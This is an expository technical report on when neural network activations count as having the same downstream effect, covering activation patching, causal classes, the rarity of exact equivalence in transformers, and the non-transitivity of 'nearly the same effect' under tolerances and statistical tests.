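# Approximate effect equivalence in neural network activations and the failure of transitivity

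## What it means for two activations to have the same effect

Two internal states of a neural network are effect-equivalent if setting the network to either one produces the same downstream result. Researchers who want to explain how a network works use this relation to sort an enormous number of states into a manageable number of groups, reasoning that differences within a group don't affect what the network does next. Because two states very rarely have exactly the same effect, current methods accept states whose effects are nearly the same. But sorting states into groups this way requires a transitive relation, and "nearly the same" is not transitive.

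### Activations, interventions and the effect map

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *activation* for the vector at a given layer and token position, as does this report. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so changing one activation can affect only the later layers at that position and the positions after it.

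An *intervention* overwrites an activation in the middle of a run. The most common kind is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual, and the experimenter checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have changed. The patched output usually falls between the outputs of the two unpatched runs. Repeating the procedure at other layers and positions shows where the model stores the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

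Effect equivalence concerns only what an activation does in a model, not what it resembles, which is why researchers intervene. In one example, Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Translated directly into vocabulary terms, the vector was closest to "France", with "Paris" third. Inserting it into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

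The new vector doesn't have to come from another run, since an experimenter can write in any vector of the right length. So for a fixed prompt, layer and position, we can define the *effect map* F, where F(h) is the next-token distribution that results when the activation there is set to h. F includes all the computation from the chosen layer onward. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) also treat this computation as a single function in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Two activations a and b are exactly effect-equivalent when F(a) = F(b).

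Two activations can have the same effect on one prompt and different effects on another. Grant and colleagues show this in a toy network by comparing a state that the network reaches by itself with a state that only an intervention produces. When a certain context input is zero, both states lead the network to answer "class A". When that input is raised to 0.9, the first state still leads to A, but the second leads to class C. They call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context, which nobody can do. Equivalence is therefore always relative to the contexts an experimenter has chosen. With several prompts, F(h) becomes a list of distributions, one per prompt, and two activations count as equivalent only if the whole lists agree. Adding prompts can split a group of equivalent activations but can never merge two groups.

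### Why equality of effects yields separate classes

A relation ~ on a set is an *equivalence relation* if it is reflexive (a ~ a for every a), symmetric (if a ~ b, then b ~ a), and transitive (if a ~ b and b ~ c, then a ~ c). A *partition* divides a set into non-empty classes so that every member is in exactly one class. Every equivalence relation on a set yields a partition of that set.

For each a, let [a] be the class of everything related to a. By reflexivity, a is in [a], so every member of the set is in at least one class. Suppose two classes [a] and [b] share a member c. Then a ~ c and c ~ b (by symmetry, the order does not matter), so a ~ b by transitivity. If x is in [a], then x ~ a and a ~ b, so x ~ b by transitivity, and x is also in [b]. The same argument shows that every member of [b] is in [a], so any two classes that overlap are the same class.

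Both steps depend on transitivity. Without it, c could be related to both a and b while a and b were unrelated to each other. Then [a] and [b] would be different classes that both contain c, so "the class that c belongs to" would be ambiguous.

Exact effect equivalence is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because equality is. For example, if F(a) = F(b) and F(b) = F(c), then F(a) = F(c). This is true of any function F, whether or not it comes from a neural network.

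### Causal classes and macro-variables

The construction predates its use on network activations. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, wanted to define what it is about an image that causes a behaviour in whoever or whatever sees it. An image consists of a great many pixels, and no single pixel is a plausible cause. Their term for a full low-level description, here a complete setting of the pixels, is a micro-state. They write man(I = i) for the operation of changing the image to i while leaving everything else in the world alone, and T for the target behaviour. Two images i and j are in the same *causal class* if and only if

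P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

In words, manipulating the image into i gives the same distribution over the behaviour as manipulating it into j.

The paper's running example shows why the definition mentions manipulation. Images may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely, and so does a hidden factor that also puts vertical bars into images. From observation alone, both bars would seem equally good predictors. But painting a vertical bar into an image does not change the behaviour, because the hidden factor stays the same. There are therefore only two causal classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. Similarly, an activation inside a network may carry information that correlates well with the output although no later layer uses it, which can be tested by overwriting the activation.

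*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) later extended the definition from a single behaviour to an outcome with any number of values. Two micro-states are in the same class if manipulating the system into one gives each outcome the same probability as manipulating it into the other. This definition applies directly to networks. The micro-state is an activation, the manipulation is an intervention that overwrites it, the outcome is the next token, and the condition becomes F(a) = F(b).

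A *macro-variable* is a variable with one value for each causal class. Both papers take the number of micro-states to be finite, and so the number of classes too. Take the smallest case of any interest, with four possible activations and a vocabulary of just two tokens:

| Activation | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" | Value of macro-variable C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
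| h₂ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| h₄ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The classes are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. They don't depend on how numerically close the vectors are, so h₁ and h₂ may be very different, and h₂ may be much closer to h₃ than to h₁.

Because every member of a class has the same effect, an intervention on C itself makes sense. Chalupka and colleagues define "set C to 1" as setting the micro-state to any member of class 1. The choice of member doesn't matter, since h₁ and h₂ both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9. With the coarser grouping {h₁, h₂, h₃} and {h₄}, setting the variable to its first value could give a probability of 0.9 or 0.2, depending on which member the experimenter picked, so the variable's value would no longer determine the effect. A finer grouping that separated h₁ from h₂ would be accurate but would add a distinction that makes no difference to the effect.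 The causal partition is therefore the coarsest partition that loses no causal information.

*QuoVLA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of the same form for models that control robots. It defines two internal states as equivalent if and only if the same distribution over actions is optimal for both, and shows that the resulting classes are the coarsest grouping that still determines the optimal behaviour. This relation compares optimal actions, whereas the effect map records what the network actually does. The same logic applies to both relations because each is defined by an equality.

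### What interpreters gain from such variables

Anyone with a neural network's weights can compute every step, so the low-level causal facts are fully available, unlike those of a brain or an economy. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that an account at this level gives people no understanding of the principles behind the model's behaviour. They want a simpler causal model that is still faithful to the network, and they build it using three operations. One of these, "value merge", divides a variable's values into classes and replaces each class with a single value.

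Brevity is only part of the appeal. The same paper uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target, which is false. "Red" is the better answer because the bird's behaviour changes at the boundary between red and other colours. An explanation of a language model that cites one exact vector of several thousand numbers has the same fault as "crimson", since it suggests that changing any of those numbers would have changed the model's behaviour.

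*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of this kind of merge in a small network. The network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its task begins with checking whether the first two match. Two hidden units do this check. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The units' values are therefore (0, 0) if the inputs match, (1, 0) if the first is larger, and (0, 1) if the second is larger. The high-level variable records only whether the two units are equal, so it merges (1, 0) with (0, 1).

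The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be merged into one class because both units connect to the next layer with identical weights. The units affect the rest of the network only through their sum, so the two activations have exactly the same effect. However, checking whether the units are equal does not always identify the class. An experimenter could set the pair to (0.5, 0.5), a state no permitted input produces. The units are then equal, as they are at (0, 0), but their sum is 1, so the effect is the same as that of (1, 0). A description of a class can be correct for the states a network normally reaches and fail for others, so a claim about causal classes has to specify the states it covers.

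The definition does not guarantee useful classes. If every micro-state had a different effect, each state would form its own class. Chalupka and colleagues reserve the term "macro-variable" for cases in which the classes have more than one member. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016), which applies the same definitions to climate data, notes that there is no prior reason to expect such variables to be common. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has macro-variables.

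### Measuring how far two effects differ

So far two effects have been either equal or unequal. Experiments return something finer, since two distributions can differ by a lot or a little. An *effect distance* d(a, b) measures how far apart F(a) and F(b) are. The standard choice is the total variation distance: for each token, take the absolute difference between its two probabilities, add these up over the vocabulary, and halve the sum,

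d(a, b) = ½ Σₜ |F(a)(t) − F(b)(t)|.

The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. For h₁ and h₃ in the table, the two differences are |0.9 − 0.2| = 0.7 and |0.1 − 0.8| = 0.7, so the distance is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. With only two outcomes, the distance always equals the difference in the probability of either one. For h₁ and h₂ the distance is 0, although the vectors differ.

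Total variation is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality: d(a, c) is never more than d(a, b) + d(b, c). Other common measures lack one or both of these properties. For instance, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports experiments that swap activations between two contexts of the same word and score the result in two ways. One score is the share of the ten most probable tokens that match the context the activation came from, and the other is a ratio built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. This divergence depends on the order of comparison. It is about 1.15 (in natural-logarithm units) from h₁ to h₃ and about 1.36 from h₃ to h₁.

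For exact equivalence, the choice between total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence makes no difference, because both are zero exactly when the distributions are identical. Overlap among the top ten tokens is a cruder measure, since two quite different distributions can share the same ten. If an experimenter accepts small non-zero distances, both the measure and the threshold affect which activations count as having the same effect.

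In these terms, a and b are exactly effect-equivalent when d(a, b) = 0. The classes, the macro-variable and the freedom to intervene using any member of a class all follow from d(a, b) being exactly zero. How much of this construction still holds when two activations have only nearly the same effect?

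## Why exact equality of effects almost never occurs in a continuous space

Chalupka and colleagues, who introduced the definition of a causal class, later applied it to climate data. In that paper, they wrote that the conditions for a non-trivial macro-variable amount to "a measure-zero event when taken in their strict form". In their view, any science that discusses macro-variables must presuppose that these conditions hold at least approximately.

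A set has *measure zero* if it takes up no volume in the space around it, like a line in a plane. A random draw from a distribution with a density has probability zero of landing in such a set, although landing there is logically possible. Suppose we draw the probability of "Paris" for each of the four activations in the earlier table independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probabilities for h₁ and h₂ give a point in a unit square, and the two activations are equivalent only if that point falls exactly on the diagonal, which has no area. The same is true of the other five pairs. Equality is a stricter condition with a larger vocabulary, because two distributions over V tokens must agree on V − 1 separate numbers.

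A single trained function F produces the effects of all the network's activations, so these effects are not independent draws, and training might make F give many activations the same effect. We therefore have to look at F itself. The original theory does not help much, because it deals with finitely many micro-states, and Chalupka and colleagues leave continuous target behaviours out of scope in their work on images. An activation has hundreds or thousands of continuous coordinates, and its effect is a list of probabilities that vary continuously with them.

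### The shape of an exact class

The *level set* of F at a distribution p is the set of all activations h with F(h) = p. The non-empty level sets are the causal classes, so we need to know how big they are.

Suppose F is smooth and takes an activation with d dimensions to an effect with k free dimensions. Its Jacobian J is the k × d matrix of partial derivatives, and a small step δ changes the effect by approximately Jδ. Near a typical activation, the level set has dimension d minus the rank of J. For a generic smooth map that rank is as large as it can be, which leaves two cases:

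- If d is larger than k, level sets have dimension d − k.
- If d is at most k, level sets consist of isolated points.

For example, suppose the activation is a pair (x, y), the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome", and the probability of "Paris" is 1/(1 + e^−(x+2y)). Here d = 2 and k = 1, and the classes are the lines x + 2y = c. The activations (0, 0) and (2, −1) both give "Paris" a probability of 0.5. With a third token, let the three tokens' scores before the softmax be x + 2y, x − y and 0. Two activations now have the same effect only if they agree on both x + 2y and x − y. These two values determine x and y, so each class is a single point.

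In the two-token version, the classes are valid equivalence classes, but there is a continuum of them, and each is a line with zero area. Two activations drawn at random therefore have probability zero of being in the same class. The macro-variable c simplifies the description by replacing two coordinates with one number, but it does not sort the activations into a manageable number of groups.

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for moving along such classes in a transformer's input embedding space. The method computes JᵀJ, finds an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. It builds on *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022), which applies the same reasoning to intermediate layers. That paper's notion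 of equivalence is slightly stricter than F(a) = F(b), because a path of constant output must also connect the two points. The theory assumes that each layer's Jacobian has full row rank, so it covers the case where d is at least k. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) shows that the classes may be curves, so a straight step along a zero eigenvector drifts off the class. Benfenati and colleagues advise small steps, though this requires more of them. The method is therefore designed to stay inside an exact class but returns activations with only nearly the same effect.

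In most current models, every exact class has zero volume, however the model was trained, unless F ignores the activation altogether. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with smooth components of the usual kinds is a *real-analytic* function of its weights and input embeddings, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. F is a composition of the same components, so it is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function that is constant on any region with volume, however small, is constant everywhere. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports large regions where the output barely changes, but by this argument the output is not exactly constant across them.

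### The final layer of a language model

A language model computes all its output probabilities from a single activation vector, so the distributions it can produce fill at most as many dimensions as that vector has. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves this for language models in general. Vocabulary size alone would suggest that d is far smaller than k, because the vocabulary is usually much larger than the activations are wide. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives an activation width of 896 for Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and Janiak and colleagues list its vocabulary size as 151,936. (The tokenizer has 151,646 tokens, and the developers enlarged the embedding matrix for distributed training.) The model's distributions still fill at most 896 dimensions. Whether any exact equivalence remains depends on the last step.

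Let u be the activation after the final normalisation, and let W be the unembedding matrix, with one row wᵢ per token. The model gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·u) / Z(u), where Z(u) = Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·u).

Suppose another activation v gives the same distribution, so that softmax(Wu) = softmax(Wv). Taking logarithms gives, for every token i,

wᵢ·(u − v) = log Z(u) − log Z(v).

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so W(u − v) is a constant vector (c, c, …, c). If no combination of W's columns yields a non-zero constant vector, then c = 0 and W(u − v) = 0. If W also has full column rank, then u = v. Under these two conditions, every equivalence class at this point in the network has exactly one member.

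Both conditions are very weak for a matrix of this shape, and anyone with the weights can check them. Full column rank requires only that 896 of the 151,936 rows be linearly independent. The other condition fails only if some vector n satisfies wᵢ·n = 1 for every token i, which is 151,936 equations in 896 unknowns.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) also provide practical evidence about the rank in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They use the same algebra to recover the final activation from output probabilities, up to an unknown linear transformation, and then train a second model to reconstruct the hidden prompt. In principle, one log-ratio per activation dimension is enough. In practice, using 100 more tokens than that, chosen at random, worked better than using the first tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first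 tokens have almost linearly dependent rows. Almost dependent rows make some activations hard to distinguish using those tokens' probabilities, even though the probabilities still differ.

### Do different prompts ever produce equivalent activations?

The classes described so far include any vector an experimenter could write into the network. The network itself produces a much smaller set of vectors, and Nikolaou and colleagues' main theorem is about that set. The theorem assumes a transformer of the kind described earlier, with real-analytic components, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, and that training consists of any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same final activation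 at their last token.

For the proof, fix two prompts and let g(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the weights are θ. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, for example weights that make an attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ. The weights that give both prompts the same activation therefore have measure zero. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that do this for any pair also have measure zero. A gradient step turns a distribution of weights with a density into another distribution with a density, so training almost surely avoids such weights too.

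The experiments support this, with no collisions among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in any model or layer. Two activations counted as a collision if the distance between them was below one millionth. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In a further test, every possible token was appended to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. None of the resulting pairs, over 343 billion per model, collided.

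The theorem is about the map from prompts to activations, whereas F maps activations to effects, so it does not prove that F is injective, meaning that F never sends two activations to the same effect. The number of prompts is also finite, which von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, calls crucial. For the embedding layer of a randomly initialised model, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves injectivity on any fixed countable set of inputs. On a continuum, a random function can fail to be injective even if any two fixed inputs have different outputs with probability one. For example, let f(x) = (x − θ)², with θ drawn from a normal distribution. Two different numbers fixed in advance have the same output only if θ is their midpoint, which has probability zero. Yet for every value of θ, f sends θ + 1 and θ − 1 to the same number, so f is never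 injective on the whole line. Nikolaou and colleagues themselves describe individual transformer components, viewed as functions of continuous vectors, as clearly non-injective, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only in an "input-restricted sense".

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch how the proof extends from activations to next-token distributions, so that different prompts almost surely give different distributions. After the last layer, the activation at the last position alone determines the distribution, so almost surely no two prompts have exactly effect-equivalent activations there.

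The same reasoning works for patching at an earlier layer. Suppose we patch the last-token activation from prompt s into a fixed prompt, then do the same with the activation from s′. The difference between the two resulting distributions is again a real-analytic function of the weights. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate s from s′ early on and make the later layers pass the activation along unchanged. So even where F has exact classes with many members, the activations that actual prompts produce almost surely fall into different classes. The argument does not show how much their effects differ, and the difference may be minute.

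### Where exact equivalence does occur

Some exact equivalences still occur because a component is not smooth, part of the activation never reaches the output, or the chosen outcome is discrete.

ReLU units, common in older networks, output zero for every negative input, so moving a unit's input from −3 to −1 changes nothing downstream. In the space of inputs to a ReLU layer, an equivalence class therefore has at least one free dimension for each inactive unit, and if every unit is inactive, the class fills a region with volume. This merging is confined to the inputs of the ReLU units. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so that vector still reaches later layers when units are inactive. Qwen2 also uses SwiGLU, a smooth alternative whose gate is exactly zero only when its input is zero.

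Unused directions are more common. Inside each layer of Qwen2-0.5B, a feed-forward block expands the activation to 4,864 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 896. This matrix discards at least 3,968 dimensions of the expanded vector, so changes along them have exactly no effect. Similarly, at the input to the last layer, an activation at an earlier position can influence the final prediction only through its keys and values, the vectors that attention passes to other positions. These contain 256 numbers in total, so at least 640 of the activation's 896 dimensions have no influence on that prediction. An interpreter can discard all these dimensions without losing anything, but the classes that remain still form a continuum.

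The final normalisation makes activations that differ only in length almost, but not exactly, equivalent. Qwen2 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Under the textbook formula, x and 2x give the same output, so each equivalence class just before the final normalisation would be a ray from the origin, and in earlier layers typically a curve. But implementations add a small constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the output slightly longer for a longer vector. If the mean square is 1 and the constant is one millionth, doubling the vector lengthens the output by about four parts in ten million. An interpreter can still safely ignore the length of the final activation, which removes one dimension out of 896.

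Rounding can turn such tiny differences into exact equality. A computer stores each coordinate with limited precision, so the set of possible activations is finite. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions (two prompts with the same activation) at 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead and found no collisions at either precision. The exact classes that rounding produces depend on the number format, so the same network can have different classes when stored at a different precision.

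The most useful exception comes from counting only the most probable token as the outcome. There are then at most as many classes as tokens, and a class can fill a large region of activation space. Apart from ties, the classes form a true partition. However, this method ignores the probabilities. An activation that gives "Paris" 0.51 and "Rome" 0.49 is in the same class as one that gives "Paris" 0.99, but in a different class from one that gives "Paris" 0.49 and "Rome" 0.51. Any other way of sorting outcomes into bins also separates nearly identical outcomes at the edges of the bins.

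### Why tests cannot confirm equality

Suppose an experimenter suspects that two activations are exactly equivalent in every context. A single prompt on which their effects differ by more than rounding error would refute this, but agreement on any finite number of prompts can't confirm it, because smooth functions can match at any finite list of points and differ elsewhere. Grant and colleagues pointed out that no one can test every context. Qwen2's vocabulary allows about 23 billion prompts of just two tokens.

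Sometimes the weights are enough to prove that a direction has no effect on any prompt. For example, a single matrix multiplication can show that the direction becomes zero when the feed-forward block shrinks its vector back to 896 numbers. Without a proof of this kind, an experimenter can report only that the effect distance stayed below some small number on the prompts tested.

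## Why "nearly the same effect" is not transitive

Two activations almost never have exactly the same effect, so an experimenter must choose a *tolerance* ε, the largest effect distance that still counts as "nearly the same". Two activations a and b are *ε-similar* when d(a, b) ≤ ε, where d(a, b) is the total variation distance between F(a) and F(b). This relation is reflexive, because d(a, a) = 0, and symmetric, because d(a, b) = d(b, a). When ε = 0, it is exact effect equivalence.

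Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome", and consider five activations:

| Activation | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

With two tokens, the effect distance is the difference in the probability of "Paris". Neighbours in the table are 0.04 apart, and all other pairs are at least 0.08 apart. If ε = 0.05, each activation is ε-similar to its neighbours and to no others. So a₁ is ε-similar to a₂, and a₂ to a₃, but a₁ is not ε-similar to a₃.

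This one failure breaks the earlier proof that classes never partly overlap. If [a] is the set of everything ε-similar to a, then [a₂] = {a₁, a₂, a₃} and [a₃] = {a₂, a₃, a₄}. The two sets share a₂ and a₃ but are not equal.

In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described the same pattern in experiments on sensation. People could not tell a weight of 10 grammes from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but they easily told 10 from 12. He summarised this as A = B, B = C, A < C, and called it the formula of the "physical continuum". He regarded it as an intolerable contradiction, which we escape by supposing that A and B differ but our senses are too coarse to notice. A better instrument does not remove the problem, because even if a microscope separates A from B, some new D between them will look the same as both.

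Lowering ε works like Poincaré's microscope. At ε = 0.03, no two of the five activations are ε-similar. But an activation that gives "Paris" 0.52 would be within 0.03 of both a₁ and a₂, which are 0.04 apart, and transitivity would fail again. Unlike in Poincaré's case, more precise measurement would not help, because an interpreter can already compute the difference between a₁ and a₂ almost exactly and chooses to disregard it.

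Software that compares numbers approximately also violates transitivity. *Tolerance Relations and Quantization* (D'Andrea, Landi and Lizzi, 2021) reproduces a Mathematica example in which b exceeds a by about 10⁻¹⁴ and c exceeds b by the same amount. Mathematica evaluates a = b and b = c as true but a = c as false. In control theory, *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (Zhang and Zhu, 2012) studies the relation between two states of a system that behave alike up to an error ε. It proves that this is an equivalence relation at ε = 0 and gives a three-state example at ε = 1 where it is not.

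### How far effects can drift along a chain

An *ε-chain* is a finite sequence of activations in which each is ε-similar to the next. The triangle inequality limits how different its two ends can be. If a is ε-similar to b, and b to c, then

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≤ 2ε.

Each step adds at most ε to the distance, so nε is an upper bound on the distance between the two ends after n steps. In the example, four steps lead from a₁ to a₅, so the bound is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The actual distance is 0.16, because every step goes in the same direction and the distances add up. Total variation never exceeds 1, so with ε = 0.05 the bound rules out nothing for 20 or more steps.

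Sossinsky (1986), in *Tolerance Space Theory and Some Applications*, calls the relation "reachable in two steps" the doubled tolerance, and defines a k-fold tolerance in the same way. A k-fold tolerance differs slightly from a threshold of kε. Without a₂, for example, a₁ and a₃ would still be within 2ε of each other, but no chain would connect them.

All of this relies on the triangle inequality, and one of the most common measures does not obey it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

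D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)).

The divergence depends on the order of comparison, so a threshold of 1.2 would make h₁ from the first section "nearly the same" as h₃, but not h₃ nearly the same as h₁. For small differences, the divergence also grows roughly with the square of the change in probability. Among the five activations, it is 0.0032 from a₁ to a₂ and 0.0033 from a₂ to a₃, but 0.0130 from a₁ to a₃, twice the sum of those two steps. From a₁ to a₅, which is four steps, it is 0.054, about 17 times the divergence of the first step.

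For rare tokens, D(P‖R) can be arbitrarily large even when D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖R) are both small. Let P, Q and R give "Paris" probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 10⁻²⁰. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.036 and D(Q‖R) is 0.004, but D(P‖R) is 0.40. Lowering the probability in R further could make D(P‖R) much larger while keeping D(Q‖R) small. The total variation distance between P and R is only 0.01, so an experimenter using total variation with ε = 0.05 would group P and R together, while one using Kullback–Leibler divergence with the same threshold would not.

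The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative. It compares each distribution with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence also breaks the triangle inequality. In the example, it is about 0.0008 for each of the first two steps and 0.0032 for both together. Its square root is a metric, meaning it obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only for identical distributions. Taking the square root does not change which pairs count as similar, because JS ≤ ε² exactly when √JS ≤ ε. Because the square root obeys the triangle inequality, if each step has a JS divergence of at most η, the divergence after n steps is at most n²η.

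A metric therefore limits the drift but does not make the relation transitive. A measure that only counts whole items, such as the overlap between the ten most probable tokens, does not make it transitive either. Suppose two activations count as similar if they share at least nine of their ten most probable tokens. Each step of a chain can replace one token, so after ten steps the first and last lists may have nothing in common.

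### "Not significantly different" fails in the same way

Sometimes an experimenter can only estimate an effect, for instance when the outcome is a property of a long sampled answer or an average over a sample of prompts. The experimenter might then treat two activations as equivalent if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their effects.

Suppose the experimenter draws 1,000 next tokens from the model under each of the five activations, and the share of "Paris" happens to equal the true probability every time. The standard test for two proportions divides their difference by its estimated standard error,

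z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the average of the two shares and n is the number of samples per activation. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is more than 1.96 in either direction. For a₁ and a₂, the size of z is 1.79, and for a₂ and a₃ it is 1.80, so neither difference is significant. For a₁ and a₃ it is 3.59, which is clearly significant. The same is true along the whole list, with no significant difference between any two neighbours and a significant one between every other pair. The test reproduces the structure that ε = 0.05 gave.

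The sample size now acts as the tolerance. With 2,000 samples per activation and the same shares, all ten pairs differ significantly. With 200, even a₁ and a₃ do not differ significantly, although a₁ and a₄ still do. The groups would change with the sample size even though the network stayed the same. A non-significant result is also weak evidence of equality, since the sample may have been too small.

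### What happens if we force transitivity

One way to get a transitive relation is to add the missing pairs. Whenever a₁ is similar to a₂ and a₂ to a₃, we declare a₁ and a₃ equivalent, and we repeat this until no pairs are missing. The resulting relation holds between two activations exactly when an ε-chain joins them. *Notes on metrics, measures, and dimensions* observes that this is always an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because a single activation is a chain, symmetric because a reversed chain is a chain, and transitive because two chains that share an endpoint can be joined. It is also the smallest equivalence relation that contains the original similarity relation, because transitivity forces the two ends of any chain into the same class.

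In the example, all five activations end up in one class, although a₁ gives "Paris" 0.50 and a₅ gives it 0.66. If the full space of activations is connected and the effect map F is continuous, then for every ε above zero, an ε-chain joins any two activations, so all activations end up in one class.

To prove this, pick an activation a and let C be the set of all activations that some ε-chain joins to a. If c is in C, then because F is continuous, every activation close enough to c has an effect within ε of c's. One more step extends the chain to any such activation, so it is in C too. C is therefore open, meaning that it contains everything sufficiently close to each of its members. If x is not in C, every activation close enough to x is ε-similar to x, so none of them can be in C, or one more step would extend the chain to x. The set of activations outside C is therefore also open. A connected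 space cannot be split into two non-empty open sets, and C contains a, so C is the whole space.

*Sobolev spaces via chains in metric measure spaces* (2024) also notes the key fact that each set of points joined by ε-chains is both open and closed. A transformer meets the conditions. Its activation space contains every vector with a given number of entries, so a straight line within the space connects any two of them. F is continuous because it is a composition of continuous functions.

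The two-coordinate activations from the previous section give an example of such a chain. The probability of "Paris" was 1/(1 + e^−(x+2y)), which is about 0.02 at the activation (−4, 0) and about 0.98 at (4, 0). The slope of this function in the x direction is never more than ¼, so increasing x by 0.2 changes the probability by at most 0.05, which is within the tolerance. Forty such moves lead from the first activation to the second. A smaller ε would require smaller moves, and therefore a longer chain.

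There are only finitely many real prompts, so the activations they produce at a given layer and position form a discrete set, which can have gaps too wide for an ε-chain to cross. According to Semmes's *A beginner's guide to analysis on metric spaces*, some pair of points has no ε-chain between them if and only if the set splits into two non-empty parts with every distance across the split greater than ε. Removing a₃ from the example leaves two such parts, {a₁, a₂} and {a₄, a₅}, because their closest points, a₂ and a₄, are 0.08 apart.

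Such a split can disappear as the experimenter collects more data, because a single new prompt that produces a₃ would rejoin the two parts. New activations can only merge the classes that chains produce. If d is the largest distance over all contexts, adding contexts can only split those classes, as with exact equivalence.

The chaining result applies in full only if we count interpolated activations, which are vectors part of the way between those that prompts produce. An interpreter can leave them out when describing how a network processes ordinary text, but must include them if a macro-variable is meant to predict the effect of writing arbitrary vectors into the network. Limited numerical precision makes the set of storable vectors finite, but chaining still works in practice as long as the smallest possible change to a vector has an effect well below the tolerance. Semmes gives a similar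 example: the rational numbers are not connected, yet they have ε-chains between any two members for every ε.

### When ε-similarity is transitive

ε-similarity is transitive if the distances satisfy the *gap condition*, which requires that no pair of activations has an effect distance greater than ε and at most 2ε. Suppose the condition holds, a is ε-similar to b, and b is ε-similar to c. By the triangle inequality, d(a, c) is at most 2ε. The gap condition then implies that d(a, c) is at most ε, so a is ε-similar to c.

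The four activations in the first section satisfy this condition for any ε below 0.35, because every distance between them is either 0 or 0.7. Setting ε to 0.01 or 0.3 therefore gives the same two classes.

The condition is sufficient for transitivity but not necessary. With a₃ removed and ε = 0.05, the only similar pairs are a₁ with a₂ and a₄ with a₅, so the relation is transitive even though a₂ and a₄ are 0.08 apart, which is inside the forbidden range. D'Andrea and colleagues give an exact test for finite sets, which uses a graph with a line between every two similar members. The relation is transitive if and only if every connected piece of the graph is complete, meaning that it has a line between every two of its members. The full example has one connected piece with only four of the ten possible lines, so its relation is not transitive.

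In the full activation space, the gap condition fails at tolerance ε whenever two activations are more than ε apart. Along the straight line from one to the other, the distance from the starting point changes continuously from 0 to its final value, so it must pass through values just above ε.

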